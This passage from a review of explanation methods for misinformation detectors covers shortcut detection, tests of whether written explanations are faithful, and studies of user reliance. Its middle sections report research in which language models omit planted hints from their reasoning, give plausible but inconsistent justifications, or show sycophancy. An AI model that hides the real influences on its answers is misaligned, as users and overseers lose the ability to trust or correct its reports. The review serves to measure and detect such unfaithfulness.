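A word can also be important to a detector's prediction without being a shortcut. In the claim "The vaccine contains no mercury", a detector that ignored "no" would be checking the wrong claim. The method in *DBR* (2025) for making language models more robust treats the words with the highest integrated-gradients attributions as shortcuts, though some of them may be important for a good reason.

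### When the inspector doesn't know what to look for

In these tests, the researchers knew which word to look for in the rankings. A developer inspecting a real detector would see "zorvex" near the top and find it odd, but might not be suspicious of an actor's name.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this difference with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, to grade knee X-rays and to recognise dog breeds. In each task, they added a visual cue to images of one class, using a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They called a model defective if adding the cue made it assign more than 85% of images from other classes to that class, and normal if every cue did so for less than 10%.

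When the researchers knew about the tag, the highlights for defective models tended to fall on it. They scored each picture of highlights by its similarity to an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For hand X-rays, the four gradient methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But the highlights also fell on the tag when the model ignored it, with scores between 0.46 and 0.61. On the dog photographs, ordinary gradients scored slightly higher for the normal model (0.76) than for the defective one (0.71). A highlight on a suspicious cue therefore doesn't prove that the model used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to researchers who knew it was there.

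To imitate an inspector who doesn't know the cue, the researchers compared normal and defective models on images without it. They concluded that the highlights gave no clear sign of the defect, but their figures are less one-sided. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 on the hand X-rays with the tag, which by the researchers' rule of thumb means that the two models' highlights were only weakly similar. However, a developer usually has one detector and no normal copy to compare it with.

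The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. Only some had been warned about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, warning |
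|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlights | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the defective model. Concept scores measure how much a model depends on features that someone has named in advance, such as "hospital tag", so they help little with a cue that nobody has thought of. Without a warning, highlights lowered the median answer for the defective model from 4 to 3, which suggests some doubt, but a 3 would not have kept the model out of use. With the warning, the median answer for the normal model fell from 4 to 3 among people who saw concept scores or no explanation, but did not change in the other two groups.

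Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, disputed the pessimistic conclusion. They first showed that the similarity measure was hard to interpret, because on simple shapes even random highlights scored 0.965 against the ideal. They then replaced the human inspector with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 defective and 100 normal models, used the explanations from 70 of each to train the classifier, and tested it on the rest. Given a single set of highlights, the classifier was right about whether the model was defective 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to at least 84% on images that belonged to the affected class but did not contain the cue.

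The highlights therefore contain information about a shortcut that people fail to notice. But that information is hard to use for finding an unsuspected shortcut, because the classifier learned from dozens of models with the same planted cue, and a developer who could build those models would already know what to look for. The experiments also used simple computer-generated shapes, so it is unclear how well the approach would work on news articles.

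### Cues that no single word carries

Blur and noise in images have close equivalents in text. An agency's name is a visible cue, because one highlighted word can reveal it. An article's length, topic and register (its general style, such as newswire) are diffuse cues, because they depend on many words at once.

Suppose a detector uses only an article's length, and its "fake" score is 0.01 × (number of words − 400). An article of 500 words scores 1.0, so the detector labels it "fake" with a probability of 73%. Removing any one word lowers the score by 0.01, so all 500 words have the same attribution. An interface that must highlight twenty words will pick them arbitrarily, and a reader will look for a meaning in them. A deletion test would show that removing twenty random words lowers the score just as much as removing the highlighted ones. This might make a developer suspicious, but it would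 not reveal that the detector relies on length.

Register is nearly as hard to see. Verma found that the average ISOT article contained about 190 of the classifier's 50,000 words and word pairs, so twenty highlights would cover roughly a tenth of those present. Verma concluded from the audit that the shortcut was a register rather than a token. Topic causes a different problem, because faithful highlights may still arouse no suspicion. If a detector has learned that stories about Congress are usually real, its explanation may highlight "Senate", which looks like a sensible word to rely on in a political article.

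Some shortcuts depend on how two texts relate. For example, a fact-checking model might accept any claim that shares enough words with the evidence. The explanation would highlight the shared words, wrongly suggesting that the model had compared the claim and the evidence carefully.

Bastings and colleagues left diffuse cues out of their tests because highlights are not a natural way to display them. They doubted that people could recognise even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen coloured words. Researchers can still plant diffuse cues by rewriting the training data. Wan and colleagues, for instance, had language models change the word choice and tone of texts. They measured word choice as the geometric mean of how often each word occurs in a huge collection of documents. If three words occur 1,000,000, 1,000,000 and 1,000 times, the mean is 100,000, so one rare word has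 a large effect. But if a detector relied on this average, every word would contribute to the cue, and no short list of highlighted words could correctly explain the detector's decision.

### Adding up many explanations

Explanations have nevertheless exposed real shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues cite medical image classifiers whose explanations highlighted doctors' marks instead of the disease, and a classifier that recognised horses by a watermark. In both cases the cue was in one place in the image, and anyone who saw it could tell it was irrelevant.

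Less obvious cues are easier to notice across many articles. A highlight on "said" in one Reuters report is unremarkable, but the shortcut was clear from Verma's list of the largest weights for the whole ISOT collection, which had "said" and "factbox" on one side and "video" and "watch" on the other. Verma didn't need to estimate these weights, because a linear classifier gives each word a single weight that can be read directly.

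For a neural network, a developer has to average each word's attributions over many articles. The average includes any errors of the attribution method, and it can hide a word that supports "real" in one context and "fake" in another. It also cannot show whether the network relies on article length. Someone still has to recognise that the words in the list have no bearing on truth. Comparing datasets can help with this, since a word that matters in only one of them is suspect. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) describe a 2022 method of this kind, but object that it works only if at least one dataset lacks the shortcut. Datasets labelled by the same procedure may share its biases.

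Their own system looks for shortcuts without starting from highlights. It gives a language model training texts without their labels and asks it to write short programs that detect surface patterns, such as whether a sentence contains "never". It keeps the patterns that predict a label in each of two separate parts of the data. Another language model then rewrites texts to remove each pattern without changing the correct answer, and the system checks whether the classifier's probability falls.

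For the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the system selected ten patterns, including shared words, negation and sentence length. The rewriting test confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. One of the strongest patterns in the data had no confirmed effect on either model. In a collection of online comments, the ten single words most associated with toxic comments were all insults. The system also selected mentions of six of the eight demographic groups that the collection's creators had marked.

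This is an advantage over waiting for someone to notice an odd highlight. But a short program cannot capture every shortcut, and Ravuru and Srivastava say that their system cannot find those based on topic or style, which matter most in ISOT. Because the rewriting may remove several patterns at once, it can also exaggerate the effect of each.

### What a test on unfamiliar publishers adds

A developer who suspects only that publishers differ can use a source-disjoint test to detect a shortcut without having to describe it. If a detector recognises publishers by their register, article length or photo credits, its accuracy will tend to fall on publishers that weren't in its training data.

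However, the test doesn't identify the cue, and it misses cues that many publishers share. If the shared cue is a word such as "shocking", an explanation could reveal it immediately. An explanation is also available when nobody has recorded who published the articles.

Explanations give little idea of how much a shortcut will hurt a detector's performance. Verma's list of weights showed that a logistic regression depended on newswire habits, but only a test on new subjects showed that the model's average precision fell from 0.9985 to 0.9018.

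A developer can use the two together by first testing on unfamiliar publishers, then adding up the attributions for the articles the detector got wrong. If a word looks suspicious, Adebayo and colleagues advise examining items that contain it and producing the explanation for the label it seems to favour. Given the false alarms in their study, the developer should also change the word and run the detector again. Replacing "Reuters" with another name is easy, but rewriting an article in a different register is riskier because it may alter the article's claims. When Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 rewritten examples that their system had accepted, the original label no longer held for six.

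## Does a written explanation state the reasons behind the verdict?

Unlike a highlight, which can only mark parts of the input, a written explanation can contain anything. It can describe a cue that no single word carries, such as an article's register, and explain why a word mattered. It can also cite evidence the detector never received. The ways it goes wrong depend largely on how the system produces it.

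### Four ways to produce a written explanation

Some early systems shortened fact-checks that people had already written. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) used PolitiFact reports of about 900 words, each ending with a short justification of the ruling. The researchers hid the justification and trained a small language model to select the four sentences from the rest of the report that best matched it. Another model predicted which of PolitiFact's six labels the same report supported. Its macro F1, the average F1 score across the six labels, was 0.313. Training the two models together raised this to 0.323.

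The selected sentences give a fact-checker's reasons, so they are usually sound. But with an F1 that low, the model's verdict must often have differed from the fact-checker's. It might label a claim "false" and display four sentences that explain why PolitiFact rated it "half true".

Even when the verdicts match, the model may have relied on other parts of the report. A version given only the sentences closest to the human justification had a macro F1 of 0.300, slightly below the 0.313 for the whole report. Training the two models together also made the selected sentences match the justification slightly less well. The researchers suspected that the model needed slightly different sentences to predict a ruling than people use to justify it. The data may also have contributed. *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations* (2023) reports that some justifications in the original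 dataset are just the last five sentences of the article.

If nobody has checked a claim yet, there is no fact-check to summarize, but a language model can take the claim and the detector's verdict and write a justification. However, the model can often justify the opposite verdict just as fluently. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that models may give coherent but misleading reasons because of bias, hallucination or sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user).

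*Predicting and Explaining Truthfulness* (2021) reports that, on a dataset based on FEVER, verdicts and explanations were more coherent with each other when one model generated them jointly. Joint generation makes it less likely that a user will see the verdict "false" above a paragraph that supports the claim, but it doesn't establish that the reasons in the paragraph led to the verdict.

A model can also write its reasoning before its verdict, but that verdict may already have been likely before it wrote anything. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four language models judged sources, with and without written reasoning. The models responded to the style in which a source described its methods, but they treated impossible statistics almost exactly like valid ones, even when they wrote out their reasoning. A detector with the same weakness could write a careful paragraph about a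 study's methods and still miss that its percentages were impossible.

Finally, a language model can put another detector's attributions into words. For the invented four-word detector, it would receive the table in which "Reuters" contributes −3.0 and might write, "The article cites an established news agency, which suggests careful reporting." The first half fairly describes the attribution. The second half comes from the language model, because the detector has no measure of careful reporting. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) identifies adding prior knowledge in this way as a source of error. The attributions may also be wrong, and then even a perfectly worded description of them would mislead.

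### Adding a cue and looking for it in the explanation

One common test adds a cue that should not affect the answer. A tester might ask a detector about a claim, then ask again after adding "I'm fairly sure this one is false." If the verdict changes from "true" to "false", the added sentence probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The result is the share of changed verdicts whose explanations mention the sentence. If the sentence changes 40 of 200 verdicts and 10 of those 40 explanations mention it, the rate is 25%.

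Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test in 2023. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied it to models that write long reasoning. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that in their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints at a rate of 25% and DeepSeek-R1 at 39%. Young then tested 12 newer models with published weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, using six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models were least likely to mention hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to the user's opinion (53.9%).

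These percentages depend on the method used to decide whether a text mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic methods to the same data and got overall rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. On hints about the user's opinion, one method counted as faithful 883 explanations that a language-model judge rejected, while the judge accepted only two that the method rejected. If a model writes "the user thinks it's false, but let me check", judges could reasonably disagree about whether that acknowledges an influence. Differences in method, as well as in the models, may therefore have contributed to the rise from 25% to nearly 90%.

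Many reasoning models produce a long working text before a short answer, and an interface may show only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 such models.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Working text only | 55.4% |
| Both texts | 32.3% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A user who saw only the answer would have learned about the hint in about a third of cases. A developer who tests the working text is therefore testing a different explanation from the one users read.

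None of these experiments used news claims, but the method would be easy to apply to them. Khan and colleagues found that an outlet's name could sway several models' judgements of journalistic standards. A tester could put different outlets' names on the same article and check whether the explanation mentions the name whenever the verdict changes.

The test works only if the cue changes some answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that better models will resist such cues, leaving fewer cases to examine. A model that ignores one cue could still misreport other influences on its verdicts.

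Unfaithful reasoning can also occur without a planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for solutions that reached an answer through a clearly illogical step without acknowledging it. In a separate conversation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified such steps in all 13 of its own solutions where a person had confirmed one, and the researchers suggest that the strongest models are aware of these errors. But it also flagged 40 other solutions, for a total of 53 out of 69, so it would have caught most of the 13 even by flagging at random.

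### Changing the claim

A related test edits the claim itself. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted words until a model changed its answer, then checked whether its new explanation mentioned them. In one example, the model had to decide whether a description of a man in a black suit supported or contradicted the sentence "A tall person in a suit". It answered neither, because not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model reasonably switched to "contradiction", but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the colour.

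The researchers tested systems built on T5, an older language model, on three datasets. For one system that answered commonsense questions, they could change the answer to 67% of the items by inserting a word. The explanation left out the inserted word in 88% of those cases, so they detected an unfaithful explanation for about 59% of all items (0.67 × 0.88). The highest rates on the other two datasets were 37% and 52%. The researchers also checked 800 explanations for paraphrases of the inserted words and found none.

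The rate covers only reasons connected with the inserted words, so it does not estimate how many explanations are unfaithful overall. A longer search would probably find more insertions that work. An insertion might also have changed the answer indirectly, by making the model give more weight to another part of the text. The researchers thought this was rare and argued that the explanation should still mention the words that triggered the change.

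A model can also pass the insertion test without stating its actual reasons. If it repeats the whole claim in every explanation, the explanation will always contain the inserted word. If no insertion changes the answer, the usual scoring treats the explanation as faithful, although this shows only that the answer is stable. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) make both objections in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*. In their experiments with models trained to follow instructions, no insertion changed the answer for between 10% and 70% of the items.

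Later versions use a language model to write more natural insertions. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), for example, uses 20 insertions for each item. A tester could turn "The city banned diesel cars" into "The city permanently banned diesel cars". If the verdict changes from "true" to "false", the explanation should discuss whether the ban was permanent.

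The second test in Atanasova and colleagues' 2023 paper builds a new input from the reasons in a model's explanation. One model's explanation was that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. When the researchers then gave the model the premise "People are talking", it predicted that "They are having a chat" followed, which contradicted its explanation. On a task of choosing which of two sentences defies common sense, the test found such contradictions for 23% to 40% of explanations, depending on the system.

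In most comparisons in these experiments, systems that wrote an explanation without first receiving a label did slightly worse than systems that explained a given label, although no arrangement was best in every comparison. The experiments therefore also cast doubt on the idea that an explanation is more faithful if the model writes it before choosing an answer.

A tester can also change whatever the explanation presents as decisive, an approach that *Position* (2026) describes for written reasoning. Suppose a detector rejects an article, and its explanation is that the article names no source. The tester adds a named source and runs the detector again. If the verdict stays the same and the new explanation gives a different reason, the missing source was probably not decisive.

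### Changing the reasoning

When the reasoning comes before the verdict, a tester can edit the reasoning and leave the claim alone. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, used four such edits, which earlier researchers had developed:

- stop the reasoning early and ask for an answer;
- insert a mistake into one step and let the model continue;
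- reword the first part without changing its meaning and let the model continue;
- replace all the reasoning with meaningless symbols, such as a row of dots.

If the answer depends on the reasoning, every edit except the rewording should change it. Sun and colleagues measured how far the model's preference for its original answer fell after each edit. If a detector gave the verdict "false" a probability of 0.90 after its full reasoning and 0.88 when a row of dots replaced that reasoning, the fall would be only 0.02, and the reasoning would have contributed almost nothing.

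That result wouldn't prove that the written reasoning misstates the reasons for the verdict. A person who recognises a hoax at once may afterwards describe correctly what gave it away, and a model might conceivably do the same. Presenting the written reasoning as the process that led to the verdict would still be misleading.

Deleting a detector's written analysis to see whether the verdict changes can also give a misleading result. For example, a detector might be biased against a particular outlet and therefore write a hostile analysis of its article. The verdict depends on that analysis, so the reasoning passes the test. But the analysis leaves out the outlet, which is the reason a user would most want to know.

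Another test changes the model instead of the text. Researchers use further training to make the model unlearn the knowledge in one reasoning step, then check whether its answer changes. If it changes for three of five steps, Sun and colleagues give the reasoning a score of 0.6. They point out that this test also misses anything that influenced the reasoning without appearing in it. It could therefore miss the detector's bias against the outlet.

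### Comparing the causes inside the model

Yeo and colleagues tried to examine more than the explanation's text by comparing what happens inside a model when it answers and when it explains. An activation is the list of numbers that represents a word in one layer of the model. Activation patching measures how much one activation matters, in four steps.

1. Run the model on the original input and record the activations. Suppose it gives its answer a probability of 0.90.
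2. Replace a few words so that a different answer becomes correct, and run the model again. The probability of the original answer falls to 0.10.
3. Repeat the second run, but copy in one activation from the first. If the probability rises to 0.60, the effect of that activation is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50.
4. Do the same for the other activations, one word and one layer at a time.

The researchers repeated the procedure for the words of the explanation. They compared the effects on the answer with the effects on the explanation using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the effects are in the same proportions and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. If three activations have effects of 0.5, 0.1 and 0 on the answer, but 0.1, 0.5 and 0 on the explanation, the similarity is 0.38. Effects of 0.25, 0.05 and 0 on the explanation would give 1, because only the proportions matter.

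Replacing words with plausible alternatives avoids some of the problems that unnatural text causes. Earlier researchers had disrupted the input with random noise, which left one of Yeo and colleagues' models unable to distinguish between the two answers. But the replacements must be the same length as the original words, and the method requires access to the model's activations and cannot measure anything before the first replaced word.

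Even perfect similarity would not show that the explanation is correct. The sentences "The agency's name made the article credible" and "The agency's name made the article suspicious" could both depend on the same activations for "Reuters". At most one is a faithful account of the verdict, but the comparison doesn't measure what the sentences mean.

### Quality scores that measure something else

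Developers of misinformation detectors often evaluate explanations without any of these tests. In *REFLEX*, Kong, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 2, a 2023 language model, to produce a verdict and an explanation. Their system also adjusts the model's activations to keep the two consistent. They used ChatGPT to rate whether each explanation was consistent with the claim's truth label (misleadingness), whether it was logical and well grounded (soundness), and how readable it was. The table shows the average ratings on a collection of professionally checked claims.

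| Explanations from | Misleadingness (lower is better) | Soundness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with the correct verdict supplied | 1.52 | 4.73 | 4.72 |
| ChatGPT, without evidence | 1.97 | 4.44 | 4.68 |
| REFLEX | 1.79 | 4.83 | 4.80 |

The explanations in the top row were rated the least misleading, although ChatGPT had been given the correct verdict and so had no decision of its own to explain. A good rating is therefore not evidence that an explanation describes how a detector reached its verdict. If a detector relied on the absence of the word "Reuters", a faithful explanation would cite that absence and would probably get a low rating for soundness.

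Kong and colleagues call their explanations faithful, by which they mean consistent with the instructions, the context and the explanation's own logic. They trained the model on explanations written by people because they considered these a better guide to human reasoning. REFLEX may well give readers better arguments, and its macro F1 of 0.65 was the highest in the comparison on this collection, but the ratings don't show whether those arguments influenced its verdicts.

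*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built a similar score into training. The model checks whether a claim agrees with a document and earns a reward when its explanation enables a weaker language model to choose the correct label. This encourages clear and informative explanations, but an explanation could also earn the reward by describing evidence the model did not use, or perhaps just by revealing the label.

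Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues' *NOTAI.AI* (2026) comes closer to testing faithfulness. Their system detects AI-written text, not misinformation, using 22 features such as average word length, comma counts and the score from a separate neural detector. It calculates a SHAP attribution for each feature, and a language model turns the strongest ones into a short explanation. Two other language models compared 500 of these explanations with the attributions, checking whether each gave the right values and directions, matched the prediction and avoided unsupported claims.

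The two judges, Gemma and Qwen, accepted 98.6% and 94.5% of the explanations. They agreed on 93.8% of the 454 explanations for which both gave a usable answer, but this is less impressive than it sounds. If two judges accept nearly everything, they will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two judges would agree about 93.1% of the time by chance, and kappa is only 0.103, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The published figures imply that Qwen rejected 25 explanations and Gemma rejected 7, with only 2 in common. The wording may be accurate in most cases, but the judges rarely agreed on which explanations were exceptions.

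The attributions add up almost exactly to the detector's score, but one of the most influential features is the score from the separate neural detector. A user can read a correct explanation that the neural detector's score was high and still not know what in the text made it high.

### Do larger models give more faithful explanations?

Many of the worst results come from small or old models, so newer ones might explain themselves better. Mayne and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for this. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next.

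A model might predict whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Another language model, acting as the observer, then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

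If the observer's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%, so every model's explanations helped. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. Plausibility alone is unlikely to explain this advantage, because a stronger model should be at least as good at inventing a convincing reason. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of their own decisions.

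Gains rose steadily with model size among the six Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the commercial models. The smallest Qwen 3 model's explanations led all five observer models to the wrong prediction in 15.1% of cases, compared with 7.4% for the largest Qwen 3 model and 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

One of GPT-5.2's misleading explanations concerned a self-driving car that could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to continue, and gave as its reason the principle that one should not actively intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. The principle sounded reasonable, and the researchers needed the second question to see that the model did not apply it consistently.

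The study used medical, business and census records and moral dilemmas, and the cases in each pair differed in at most two features. The problem is harder for misinformation detectors, because two articles can differ in thousands of ways. An explanation could also improve an observer's predictions without mentioning a shortcut the detector uses, as long as the shortcut stays the same in the test cases. For example, if every test article came from Reuters, the observer could predict the verdicts without knowing that the detector relied on the Reuters name.

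### Different tests, different answers

Whether larger models do better also depends on the test. Yeo and colleagues tested Gemma 2 models of different sizes in three ways. They inserted words that might change the answer, applied activation patching, and used CC-SHAP, which compares each input word's Shapley value for the answer with its value for the explanation. The table shows the scores, multiplied by 100, for the models trained to follow instructions.

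| Task | Model size (billions of parameters) | Inserted words | CC-SHAP | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 2 | 57 | 74 | 25 |
| Commonsense questions | 9 | 57 | 89 | 39 |
| Commonsense questions | 27 | 59 | 15 | 37 |
| Finding the illogical sentence | 2 | 28 | 98 | 44 |
| Finding the illogical sentence | 9 | 78 | 91 | 40 |
| Finding the illogical sentence | 27 | 81 | 76 | 51 |

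On the second task, the largest model's explanations were the most faithful by the inserted-word test and the least faithful by CC-SHAP. The two tests use different scales, so only their rankings can be compared. Each task also had just 100 items. A company could still use these results to present either the largest or the smallest model as the most faithful.

Sun and colleagues investigated the disagreement by training three small models to do better on one test and measuring the effect on the others. Training on one kind of reasoning edit improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If the edits measured the same property, improvements should have carried over more reliably. Training on the unlearning test raised scores on the other tests more consistently, in 47 of 55 comparisons. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) also found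 in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that two faithfulness measures could differ substantially on which of a model's explanations were most faithful.

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Parcalabescu and Frank argue that existing tests of faithfulness measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together when the input changes. A contradiction between outputs is good evidence against an explanation. But each test checks only some kinds of consistency, and a model can be consistent in many ways without revealing what produced its verdict.

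A team building a detector can still choose tests that suit its explanations. If the detector summarises human fact-checks, the team should first check that each summary supports the verdict. If a language model explains its own verdict, the team can test the explanation by adding cues or editing the claim. Editing the model's reasoning is a useful test only when the model writes that reasoning before the verdict.

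When a language model describes another detector, the team can test individual statements by running that detector. The method in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* automates this, with up to three checks for each doubtful statement. If a draft explanation includes the claim that the detector would have flagged the article without the word "Reuters", the system can delete the word, rerun the detector and drop the sentence if the verdict stays the same.

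A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the team should also run the detector repeatedly on the same unedited input to see how often its verdict changes. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate, so the team should test with the exact instructions the detector will receive once deployed.

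## Do highlights help people notice when the detector is wrong?

A developer can check highlights with deletion tests or planted shortcuts, but a reader usually has only the item, the verdict and the highlighted words. Helpful highlights would lead the reader to accept the verdict when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Accepting a wrong verdict is called overreliance.

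### Measuring reliance

Many experiments report how often people agree with a detector, but this figure alone cannot show whether an explanation helped. Suppose a detector gives 100 verdicts, 75 of them right, and two groups using different interfaces each accept 70. One group could have accepted only right verdicts, while the other accepted all 25 wrong ones.

| Interface | Right verdicts accepted (of 75) | Wrong verdicts accepted (of 25) | Users' correct answers (of 100) |
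|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 5 | 85 |
| B | 45 | 25 | 45 |

Rejecting a wrong true-or-false verdict leaves the user with the right answer, so users of interface A are correct 65 + 20 = 85 times. Users of interface B accept every wrong verdict, yet both groups agree with the detector 70% of the time.

The final answer also doesn't show what people thought before they saw the detector's verdict. If someone already believed a hoax and the detector then labels it true, the detector didn't cause their agreement. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found that people used 73% of a system's correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones, but some of them might have reached the same conclusions from the evidence they could open.

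To measure the detector's influence, researchers can ask people for an unaided judgement, show them the verdict, and ask again. They can then count how often a wrong answer became right and how often a right answer became wrong. They also need to ask twice about some items without showing a verdict, because people sometimes change their minds just from rereading a text.

According to Warren and colleagues, asking people to commit to an answer first is a technique for reducing overreliance. On a real website, people often see the label and the post together, so an experiment that asks for a first judgement may underestimate how often readers would follow a wrong verdict.

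### Lower agreement with word heatmaps

*Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studied people choosing news to share. Participants went through a queue of headlines, half of them true, until they had shared 12 stories. They could also skip a story or report it as fake, and they could click to see an assistant's verdict. The assistant combined four models, most of them recurrent networks. The researchers arranged the queue so that one wrong verdict followed every three right ones, which fixed the assistant's observed accuracy at 75%.

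The interface had four kinds of explanation:

- a heatmap that coloured the words of the headline and related articles by their attention weights;
- a bar for each related article, showing how much it counted;
- a chart comparing the influence of the source, the article text and the headline;
- the three most important sentences of each article.

One group saw only the heatmaps, another saw the other three displays, and a third saw all four. A fourth group saw the verdict without an explanation, and a fifth had no assistant. The results cover 201 people.

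| Explanation shown with the verdict | Agreement with the assistant | Users' estimate of its accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.70 | 53.05% |
| Word heatmaps | 0.51 | 45.55% |
| Article and source displays | About 0.70 | 58.70% |
| All four | About 0.70 | 50.38% |

Mohseni and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped people avoid overtrust. In their view, heatmap users discovered that the assistant was reacting to keywords and sensibly relied on it less. Users' comments partly support this. When asked how the assistant worked, 63.5% of heatmap users mentioned keywords, compared with 17.9% of those who saw no explanation. A detector that depends on keywords may also do worse on new material, so some distrust could be justified even if it has been right 75% of the time.

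However, agreeing less often with a mostly correct assistant can also make people less accurate. If heatmap users accepted right and wrong verdicts equally often, they would have been correct on 0.75 × 0.51 + 0.25 × 0.49 = 50.5% of stories, about as good as guessing. With an agreement rate of 0.70, the figure would be 60%. In the best case, heatmap users rejected every wrong verdict and were correct on 76% of stories. These figures assume that skipped stories had the usual share of wrong verdicts. Mohseni and colleagues did not split agreement by whether the assistant was right, so their result is consistent with either case.

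The users' estimates of the assistant's accuracy are evidence against the favourable reading. Every group underestimated its 75% accuracy, and the heatmap group did so by the most. Near the end of the study, the researchers asked people to guess the assistant's verdict before seeing it. Heatmap users were right 54.65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and people who saw all four displays were right 62.20% of the time. Users who could hardly predict the assistant's verdicts probably had little idea which ones to reject.

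Heatmap users may also have paid less attention to the assistant. They used it less than the people who saw all four displays, and the researchers' measure of agreement seems to count only stories for which a participant had opened the verdict. Ignoring the assistant would lower this measure even if people noticed none of its errors. Because the heatmaps showed attention weights, the keywords that discouraged people may not have been the ones that influenced the models' verdicts.

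Explanations did not clearly increase the proportion of shared stories that were true. Of the stories shared by people who saw all four displays, 75.05% were true, compared with 68.4% for people with no assistant. But the researchers found no significant improvement over showing the verdict alone.

### Faithful highlights can make an error more convincing

Mohseni and colleagues varied the kind of explanation but not how faithful it was. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, did vary faithfulness, but their classifiers detected offensive tweets instead of misinformation. Participants labelled 15 tweets on their own, then labelled them again while seeing a classifier's verdicts. Some saw four highlighted words that had influenced the classifier, others saw four random words highlighted, and the rest saw no highlights.

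The researchers checked the highlights with a version of the sufficiency test, giving a classifier only the four highlighted words. The most accurate classifier, a small neural network, reproduced the original verdict on 98% of tweets when given the faithful highlights and on 74% when given the random words.

The table shows how often people changed their answer to match the verdict, as a share of the opportunities to do so.

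| Classifier's accuracy | Highlights | Changed to a right verdict | Changed to a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 32% | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 19% | 17% |
| 97% | None | 26% | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 27% | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 19% | 13% |
| 76% | None | 33% | 11% |

With the 97%-accurate classifier, people were much more likely to give up a correct answer when they saw faithful highlights (36%) than when they saw none (6%). The difference was statistically significant, but each person saw only about one wrong verdict from this classifier. With 286 valid participants in nine groups, the gap probably represents about ten people. The 76%-accurate classifier made three or four mistakes per person, and highlights barely changed how often people adopted them.

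Random highlights made people more suspicious of the 76% classifier. People who had initially made the same mistake as the classifier changed to the right answer in 19% of cases with random highlights, 9% with faithful ones and 5% with none. But people shown random highlights also more often abandoned correct answers that the classifier supported, in 5% of cases compared with 1% in the other two groups. Nonsensical highlights may therefore have lowered trust in general, which could also explain the low agreement among Mohseni and colleagues' heatmap users.

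People's reported trust did not match their behaviour. Users of the 97% classifier reported less trust with either kind of highlight (2.7) than with none (3.0), but those who saw faithful highlights followed its mistakes most often. From the trust ratings alone, the highlights would have seemed to make people more cautious.

Highlights on offensive tweets are an easy case, because the word that influences the classifier is often one that a person would find offensive too. A misinformation detector can rely on the word "said" or a photo credit, which few readers would recognise as a reason for its decision. Papenmeier and colleagues did not test highlights that look meaningful but are unfaithful, and suggest doing so in future research.

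### The same scores in a more persuasive design

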